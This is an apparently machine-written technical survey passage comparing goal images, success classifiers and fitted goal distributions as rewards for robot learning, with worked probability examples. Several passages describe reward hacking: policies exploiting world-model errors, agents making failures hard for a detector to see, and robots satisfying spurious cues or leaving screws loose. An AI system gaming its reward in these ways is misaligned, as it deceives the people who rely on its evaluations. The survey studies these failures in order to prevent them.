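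Tian, Finn and Wu (2023), in *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*, compared prediction models while keeping the planner and reward fixed. On four simulated pushing tasks, the planner minimized pixel distance to a goal image. On seven tasks at a simulated desk, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer, they found that adding the output of a success classifier trained for each task improved planning. This is some evidence that a classifier adds useful information to pixel distance, even though every goal image came from a real run and was therefore reachable.

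Tian and colleagues also show how much the outcome depends on the predicted images. When they trained a model of a desk compartment sliding open to produce more realistic-looking images, a standard measure of video realism improved from 22.5 to 4.9 (lower is better), but the planner's success rate fell from 58% to 10%. In other cases, realism and success improved together. They also show a model predicting that the compartment will move on its own. A classifier would correctly accept the final image of that video, but the plan would still fail.

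The same problem arises when a policy practises inside a world model instead of planning with it. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a system in which a reward model judges from generated images whether the robot has finished. Wrong predictions can therefore produce wrong rewards, and the policy may learn to exploit the world model's errors. As a safeguard, another model estimates how reliable each imagined segment is, and the system penalises those that seem badly wrong.

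Testing the judge on real videos isn't enough to rule this out. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gives the example of WorldGym, which evaluates robot policies in a world model. WorldGym's developers compared GPT-4o's judgments with labels for real robot data and measured a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.89. They then used it to judge generated videos, where its accuracy may differ.

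### Success detectors for any task

Vision-language models can judge a video against a written instruction without success examples for the task, so they could make FLO's training unnecessary. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 success detectors of this kind on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best one, Gemini 3 Flash, reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

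An accuracy of 77% is too low for a reward when successes are rare. Suppose a detector classifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly, and the robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts. The detector accepts 3.9% of all attempts correctly and 21.9% wrongly, so about 85% of rewarded attempts are failures.

Detectors were accurate when an object had visibly moved to the right or wrong place, but inaccurate when success depended on contact, such as whether a part was fully inserted. None scored above 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks of this kind. In one grasping attempt, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras showed them on the table. The detector received all three views and still classified the attempt as a success.

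Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, which came second. When the evidence was unclear, the model tended to default to success unless it found proof of failure. They checked only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed procedure, so this finding is tentative. If it holds, this tendency would be a problem in a reward, because an agent could earn more by making its failures hard to see.

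Success is hard to judge partly because the decisive detail takes up so little of the image, which is also a problem for pixel distance. When Gemini picked out the relevant region and then judged only the cropped images, its balanced accuracy rose modestly, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were based on, although for two of them the difference was tiny. One had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in its original test were failures, and in the new test it classified nearly every attempt as a failure.

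*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a detector trained on 52,598 recorded attempts. On new attempts by the same model of robot, its balanced accuracy was 95.2%. On robots and laboratories it hadn't seen, it ranked a random success above a random failure 89% of the time, but before this training, the base model did so 90% of the time. Specialised training therefore seems to help mainly with the robots in the training data.

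A detector can still be a useful reward in some settings. In tests on a real robot arm, *RoboReward* trained policies with rewards from its own model, from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and from a person. The policies trained with its own model's rewards did much better than those trained with Gemini's, and came fairly close to those trained with the person's. In the broader test by Navasardyan and colleagues, the RoboReward model had a balanced accuracy of only 0.62, so its success on that arm may not carry over to other robots. Newer general-purpose models may do better than the ones in these tests.

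None of these three studies compares a detector with the distance to a goal image. Such a comparison would change the form of the goal as well as the reward, because the detectors take an instruction in words. The instruction "Put the mug on the coaster" implies that the spoon and the arm don't matter, which a goal image and the distance to it can't convey.

### Recent systems that use both

Some recent systems combine goal-image distance with a judgement of success. The planner in *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) compares predicted images with a goal image pixel by pixel. This works for single-step tasks, such as pushing a button, but if the robot has to carry an object from A to B, minimizing pixel distance usually moves the arm straight to B without the object. The system therefore adds a second term to its objective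 that uses a vision-language model to account for the intermediate steps.

*GORDON* (2026) uses a distance to guide the robot and a classifier to confirm success. It encodes the objects in the scene and their relations, and rewards the robot for getting closer to the average encoding of the final frames from several demonstrations. Near the end of a task, the robot may be close to this average without having succeeded, so a classifier on top of the same encoder adds a bonus only when its score passes a threshold chosen on separate data.

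The average can be a poor target if successful outcomes differ. In the earlier bookshelf example, the two free slots were encoded as (0, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 0). Their average is (2, 1, 0), so the distance reward would be highest for a book halfway between the slots, where the person may want to keep the shelf free. A classifier could give no bonus there, but the distance reward would still guide the robot towards the wrong place. *GORDON* may avoid this if its encoder has learned to give equivalent outcomes similar encodings.

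No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare the two rewards with the same pictures, labels and encoder. Recent studies tend to address other questions. *Cleanly-DINO* (2026), for example, compares a reward built on DINOv2 features with two rewards that learn from the timing of video frames, and finds no relevant difference between them.

A fair test would give the goal-image distance and the success classifier the same frozen modern encoder, the same five pictures, and the labels from earlier tasks. In half of the tasks, the agent would have to reproduce the exact scene in a picture. In the other half, many different scenes would count as success. Computing each reward on both real images and the world model's predicted images would separate the reward's errors from the world model's.

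## When several examples convey the intent better and when one image does

Every difference from a goal image is an error if the person wants that exact scene. But if they would accept many scenes, most differences don't matter, and the agent has to work out which ones do. In a simple case, we can calculate how much a set of images helps with this.

### Counting the goals that fit

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) asks whether the goal of a mouse running towards a piece of cheese is that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. More generally, how can we tell a goal described by $n$ statements from one described by the same statements plus one more? A photograph of a mug on a coaster raises this problem for every detail in the frame. The goal could be just a mug on a coaster, or it could also include the handle pointing left, a spoon on the table, or both.

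Suppose the scene has 20 yes-or-no attributes of this kind, and none of them matters to the person. In each picture, every attribute is "yes" with probability one half, independently of the other attributes and the other pictures. An attribute can pass for part of the goal only if it is the same in all $K$ pictures. It is "yes" in all of them with probability $2^{-K}$ and "no" in all of them with the same probability, so the expected number of constant attributes is

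$$20\times 2^{1-K}$$

Each constant attribute may or may not belong to the goal, so $c$ of them leave $2^c$ possible goals:

| Pictures | Expected constant attributes | Average number of goals that fit | Chance that no attribute is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 3,325 | almost 0% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 3.4 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 96% |

Each extra picture halves the expected number, so the first few do most of the work.

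The result depends heavily on how much the pictures vary. If the person usually lays the table the same way, each attribute might have its usual value 90% of the time. An attribute is then constant across $K$ pictures with probability $0.9^K+0.1^K$, and the expected number of constant attributes is 11.8 for five pictures and 7.0 for ten. It takes about 26 such pictures to reduce that number to 1.25, the expected number for five evenly varied pictures.

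A network can also learn to rely on an attribute that most, but not all, of the examples share. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports this for language models trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to call a search tool. When an irrelevant cue in the prompt matched the type of task in 80% or more of the training examples, the models learned to follow the cue. At 70% or less, they mostly didn't. It is not known whether this threshold holds elsewhere, but if it held for photographs, five pictures would leave 7.5 of the 20 attributes with the same value in at least four of them. Ten pictures would leave 2.2 with the same value in at least eight, and 20 would leave 0.2 with the same value in at least 16. Five examples may therefore be less informative than the figure of 1.25 suggests.

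### Relations and alternative outcomes

For a goal such as "the fork is to the right of the plate", both objects can be anywhere on the table as long as their relation stays the same. A set of examples can show this, but an agent that looks for relations also has more coincidences to rule out. The 20 attributes form 190 pairs, and two attributes might match by chance. For example, the handle might point left exactly when the lamp is on. For each pair, the chance of a perfect match or mismatch in all $K$ pictures is again $2^{1-K}$. Five pictures leave about 12 accidental relations on average, and ten leave 0.4.

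A classifier needs fewer examples if it has already been trained on similar tasks. The few-shot classifier of Xie and colleagues had learned from earlier tasks to use relative positions and ignore lamps, so it didn't have to learn this from the five pictures.

A task can also have several distinct success states, as in the bookshelf task, where a book may go into any free slot. If the examples show the book in two slots, the goal could be "one of these two slots" or "any slot". More pictures of those two slots don't settle this, but a picture of the book in a slot the person wants to keep free, labeled "not success", settles it by ruling out "any slot".

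The examples also have to include every form. If there are four equally common forms and the person photographs successes at random, five pictures will miss a given form 24% of the time, and 12 pictures will miss it 3% of the time. A person who knows the forms can avoid these gaps by photographing each one.

### When all the examples share an accident

The calculation fails if something is the same in every picture for a reason unrelated to the goal. For example, if a person takes 80 photographs of mugs on coasters in one afternoon with the robot arm parked on the left throughout, another 80 from the same afternoon would still show the arm on the left.

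Negatives help, but only if they share the accident. Suppose they come from the robot's practice and, at first, always show the arm elsewhere:

| | Arm parked on the left | Arm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on the coaster | All the success examples | No pictures |
| Mug off the coaster | No pictures | All the negatives |

Three rules separate the two sets perfectly: "the mug is on the coaster", "the arm is on the left", and "both". If the network learns the rule about the arm, the robot can get the full reward by moving its arm to the left and ignoring the mug.

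To rule this out, the person can leave the arm where it is, take the mug off the coaster, and photograph the scene again as a negative. Suppose a classifier uses only the arm's position. If the arm is on the left in all the successes and 5% of the negatives, the ideal score $p/(p+q)$ for that position is $1/(1+0.05)$, or about 0.95. If the arm is on the left in all the negatives too, the score is 0.5, and the classifier has to use the mug to tell the sets apart.

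Even with these negative examples, the classifier can learn to require both that the robot does the job and that it parks its arm on the left afterwards. Only a success example with the arm elsewhere can correct this. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by placing the arm at random.

Negative mining corrects one of these errors and can reinforce the other. When the robot parks its arm without moving the mug, it adds the negatives that were missing. But when it puts the mug on the coaster and leaves its arm elsewhere, that image also becomes a negative, which supports the mistaken rule that success requires both the mug on the coaster and the arm parked. The active queries of Singh and colleagues can correct this only if the image scores high enough to be selected for a query.

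Some ways of collecting negatives automatically give them the same incidental features as the successes. In Xie and colleagues' rope experiment, most failures for one shape were successes for another, so the successes and failures had the same table and camera angle. Luo and colleagues recommend negatives in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the scene. The robot's movement and the background are then nearly the same as in a success, and the main difference is the object.

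The operator can also introduce an accidental cue into the images. If an operator guides the arm by hand and lets go only after a failure, a visible hand predicts success. In *PAKT*, the operator's hands stayed above the robot, out of view of both wrist cameras.

Direct measurements of such cues in reward classifiers are hard to find, but *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tested them in robot policies that learn from demonstrations. A robot had to put a cup on the left or right target, as instructed. The demonstrations used a purple cup for "left" and a green one for "right". Two policies succeeded in 95% of trials under the training conditions, but in only 77.5% and 57.5% when conditions differed from training. Training designed to remove such cues raised the two lower rates to 95% and 87.5%, respectively. Cup color doesn't explain all the failures without that training, since the weaker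 policy clearly followed it in 17.5% of trials and the other policy never did.

### When one image does better

One image is better when the person wants the exact arrangement it shows, such as when a robot has to put a workbench back as it was. All 20 attributes are then part of the goal, and one image specifies them all, while varied examples would wrongly suggest that some don't matter. Several pictures of the same arrangement can still be useful if the lighting varies, because they show which changes in the image to ignore.

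A single goal image can also accidentally protect things the person takes for granted, and varied success examples can remove that protection. Suppose the goal image shows a glass next to the coaster. If the robot knocks the glass over, the distance to the goal image increases, at least if the encoder captures the glass. A success classifier's output may not change, because if half the success examples show a glass and half don't, the classifier learns that the glass is irrelevant. The person meant only that the mug can be on the coaster with or without a glass nearby, not that the robot may break one.

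A single image is also more practical when the goal changes with every episode, because taking 80 photographs and supervising hours of practice is too much work for a table setting the robot will produce once. The user may also have only one picture of the finished task, or none.

In the last case, a program can generate an image. *PROVE* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a mobile robot has carried out a written instruction. An image generator edits a photograph of the initial scene to show a plausible outcome. The system then uses this picture to refine a written list of conditions, for example by adding that an object must be fully inside a container, supported and released. The prompt for this step includes a warning that the picture shows only one possible outcome, may contain errors and is not evidence of success. Using the picture to fill in a description instead of as the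 target avoids much of its ambiguity.

More examples can also do harm if nobody can check the labels, whereas one picture is easy to check. If 5% of success labels are wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 23% for five pictures and 98% for 80. If one picture showed the mug beside the coaster, a program that kept only what all the pictures have in common would no longer require the mug to be on the coaster. A classifier is less sensitive to one wrong label, but an agent may still learn to reproduce the mistake.

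### What a new goal costs

*VIP* (2022) defines the goal-conditioned problem as training a policy to maximise the average reward over a distribution of goals. After training, one image is enough to specify a new goal, but the policy is likely to work only for goals similar to those in training.

The systems described earlier divide the work very differently:

| System | Preparation for all goals | Extra for each new goal |
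|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned policy (Octo) | A large collection of robot recordings, plus fine-tuning | 1 picture |
| Planner with a distance cost (V-JEPA 2-AC) | Over a million hours of internet video, under 62 hours of robot video | 1 to 3 pictures, 16 seconds of computing per action |
| Planner with a few-shot classifier (FLO) | 5,490 labelled images, plus a video-prediction model | 5 pictures, planning during the task |
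| Policy trained on a classifier (VICE-RAQ) | None | 80 pictures, 25 to 75 answers, 1.5 to 4 hours of practice |
| Policy trained on a classifier (*PAKT*) | None | About 4,500 labelled images, 20 demonstrations, supervised practice |

The 20 demonstrations in *PAKT* took only about two and a half to three minutes per task.

VICE-RAQ needs a person to take or judge 105 to 155 pictures per task, while FLO needs 5,490 at the start and then five per task. FLO therefore needs fewer pictures in total once there are somewhere between 37 and 55 tasks, provided that the new tasks resemble the old ones. This comparison leaves out the resources needed for FLO's video-prediction model and VICE-RAQ's practice.

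Repetition favours a trained policy over a planner. If a task takes 20 actions and a planner needs 16 seconds for each, it computes for more than five minutes per attempt. After 17 attempts, its computing time reaches about 90 minutes, which is how long Singh and colleagues' robot practised with the mug. A faster planner would take more attempts to reach that total, but a robot that does the same job thousands of times will usually still gain from practice.

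The table also shows that the hours of practice for a new goal come from training a separate policy for each task, not from using a classifier. FLO needs no practice on a new arrangement because a planner uses its classifier.

### Fitting a distribution to the examples

Between a single image and a classifier lies a reward based on the average of the success examples and how much they vary. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, short for distribution-conditioned reinforcement learning, fit a probability distribution $p_g(s;\omega)$ to 30 to 50 successful states. The parameters $\omega$ describe the distribution, for example by its mean and spread. The policy receives $\omega$ as an input, just as a goal-conditioned policy receives a goal image, and training maximises

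$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\log p_g(s_t;\omega)\right]$$

A single goal state is a goal distribution concentrated on one point. In principle, goal distributions can express any reward $r(s)$ that depends only on the state. If $p_g(s)$ is proportional to $e^{r(s)}$, then $\log p_g(s)$ equals $r(s)$ plus a constant, which doesn't change which policy is best. In practice, the designer has to choose a family of distributions with a manageable number of parameters, and that family can express only some rewards.

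The simplest family is the Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Leaving out constants, its reward is

$$r(s)=-\tfrac12(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

This is a squared distance to the average success, with weights learned from the examples. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal, each feature has its own weight, and features that vary more among the successes get smaller weights. The off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ record which features vary together, so the reward can also depend on relations between features.

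Suppose a bowl has to stand 20 cm to the left of a plate. In the examples, the plate's position varies with a standard deviation of 30 cm around the 50 cm mark. The gap between bowl and plate averages 20 cm and varies by only 2 cm, independently of where the plate is. Here are two outcomes and three ways to score them:

| Outcome | Distance to the average success | Reward with separate weights | Reward with full covariance |
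|---|---|---|---|
| Plate at 80 cm, bowl at 60 cm (correct gap) | 42.4 cm | −1.00 | −0.5 |
| Plate at 50 cm, bowl at 40 cm (gap too small) | 10 cm | −0.06 | −12.5 |

Only the full covariance ranks the correct arrangement higher. The bowl and the plate each vary a lot in position, so separate weights give both positions little weight and don't measure the gap between them.

An incidental feature that the examples share is especially harmful here, because the fit gives a very large weight to any feature that hardly varies. If the arm's parking position varies by only 1 cm in the examples, leaving the arm 30 cm away lowers the reward by $\tfrac12\times 30^2$, or 450 points. The misplaced bowl lowers it by 12.5. The fit uses no negative examples, so pictures of failures can't correct this.

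A Gaussian also can't represent separate alternatives, because its peak lies between them. Nasiriany and colleagues use a mixture of four Gaussians for tasks with such alternatives. For images, they fit a Gaussian in the latent space of an autoencoder, with a separate variance for each latent number. A full covariance would be hard to estimate from 30 to 50 examples, because it has 1,275 distinct entries for 50 latent numbers.

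They tested each family on a different simulated task, with five training runs per method:

- With the Gaussian, a robot arm had to put a red object into a box and ignore three other objects.
- With the mixture, an agent in a flat two-dimensional world had to move an object to any one of four places.
- With the latent version, the arm had to move its hand to a fixed place and ignore visual distractions, using only images of 48 by 48 pixels.

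DisCo RL often did as well as a policy trained on the true reward, and it consistently beat VICE, which often failed to learn. Nasiriany and colleagues suggest that 30 to 50 examples were too few for VICE, since its developers had used hundreds to thousands. The result therefore mainly supports using the fitted distribution when there are few examples. It doesn't show how much the fit improves on a plain distance, because Nasiriany and colleagues didn't train a policy on the distance to one of the examples. The only task with images had a fixed target for the hand, so it didn't test whether the method can learn a relation between objects from images.

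A second version, conditional DisCo RL, handles goals that change with every episode. It breaks a long task, such as putting four blocks in their places, into one sub-task per object. For each sub-task, a person supplies 30 to 50 pairs of states. One state shows the sub-task complete, and the other shows the final arrangement of the whole task. A Gaussian fitted to these pairs then turns any new final arrangement into a goal distribution for each sub-task:

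$$\bar\mu=\mu_1+\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}(s_f-\mu_2)$$

Here $s_f$ is the new final state, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average sub-task and final states, and $\Sigma_{12}$ and $\Sigma_{22}$ are blocks of the covariance matrix. In the pairs for the red block, that block has the same position in the sub-task state as in the final state, so the formula puts its target at the new final position with almost no spread. The other blocks can be anywhere while the red one is being placed, so their positions keep a wide spread and hardly affect the reward.

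After this preparation, a new goal requires one final state. The program also speeds up learning by reusing old attempts across goals. It replaces the mean with a state that the robot reached and draws the covariance from those already used.

Conditional DisCo RL completed more sub-tasks than VICE or a goal-conditioned policy in three simulated environments with random final arrangements. The goal-conditioned policy was rewarded using the true distance to the final state, but it had to pursue the whole arrangement at once. It also lacked the example pairs that conditional DisCo RL used, so the gap reflects this extra information as well as the form of the goal. All three environments provided object positions rather than images.

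### What final pictures can't show

Some parts of a person's intent, such as how the robot should reach the result, don't appear in pictures of the result, so neither reward can learn them from those pictures. A full mug may have tilted on the way, or the arm may have pressed too hard. In a contact test in *PAKT*, the peak force of an arm moving against a hard surface was 22.5 newtons with one controller and 46.5 with a simpler one. A photograph taken afterwards could look the same in both cases.

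A reward can account for how a task is done if it also depends on actions. Nasiriany and colleagues point out that such a reward can be expressed as a goal distribution by adding the previous action to the state. But a photograph of a finished task doesn't show the action, so the person would have to record demonstrations or write a rule. *PAKT* handles part of the problem outside the reward by limiting speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) in the control software.

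The reward can also fail to reflect side effects. A camera on the robot's wrist won't show a glass that the elbow has knocked off the table. Even a visible side effect may not change a reward that depends on only one object. When Luo and colleagues trained an arm to open the middle drawer with Robometer's scores as the reward, attempts that opened the upper drawer, with or without the middle one, rose by 15.7 percentage points. Failures made up 10.9 of those points, and successes with this side effect made up the other 4.8. Training on the simulator's measure of the middle drawer increased such successes by a similar amount, 3.4 points, though these figures are uncertain by several points.

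Luo and colleagues tried giving no reward if any other object moved, but this failed because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers slightly. A usable rule has to specify how much disturbance is acceptable, and photographs of open drawers don't show that.

Other facts are not visible even in a clear view of the right object. A toy held just above a towel can look as if it is resting on the towel, which may be why a model tested in *RoboReward* gave such an attempt full marks. A loose screw can look exactly like a tight one. In one of *PAKT*'s tasks, a robot inserts a busbar, a metal part that carries electrical power across a computer tray. A picture can show that the busbar is in place but not whether current flows through it.

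More examples don't help when a loose screw looks the same as a tight one. If 30% of the screws that look finished are loose, any reward based on that view will be the same for the loose and tight ones. The robot may even learn to leave more of them loose, because if it collects reward at every step once the screw looks finished, skipping the last turn brings the reward sooner.

The person can sometimes make the hidden fact visible by changing the task. If the robot has to pull on the part before the final picture is taken, an unfastened part may come loose, and the picture will show it. Otherwise the reward needs another sensor, such as one that measures torque on the screw. Xie and colleagues limit their method to "visually discernible goals", but note that sensors other than cameras could be used in principle.
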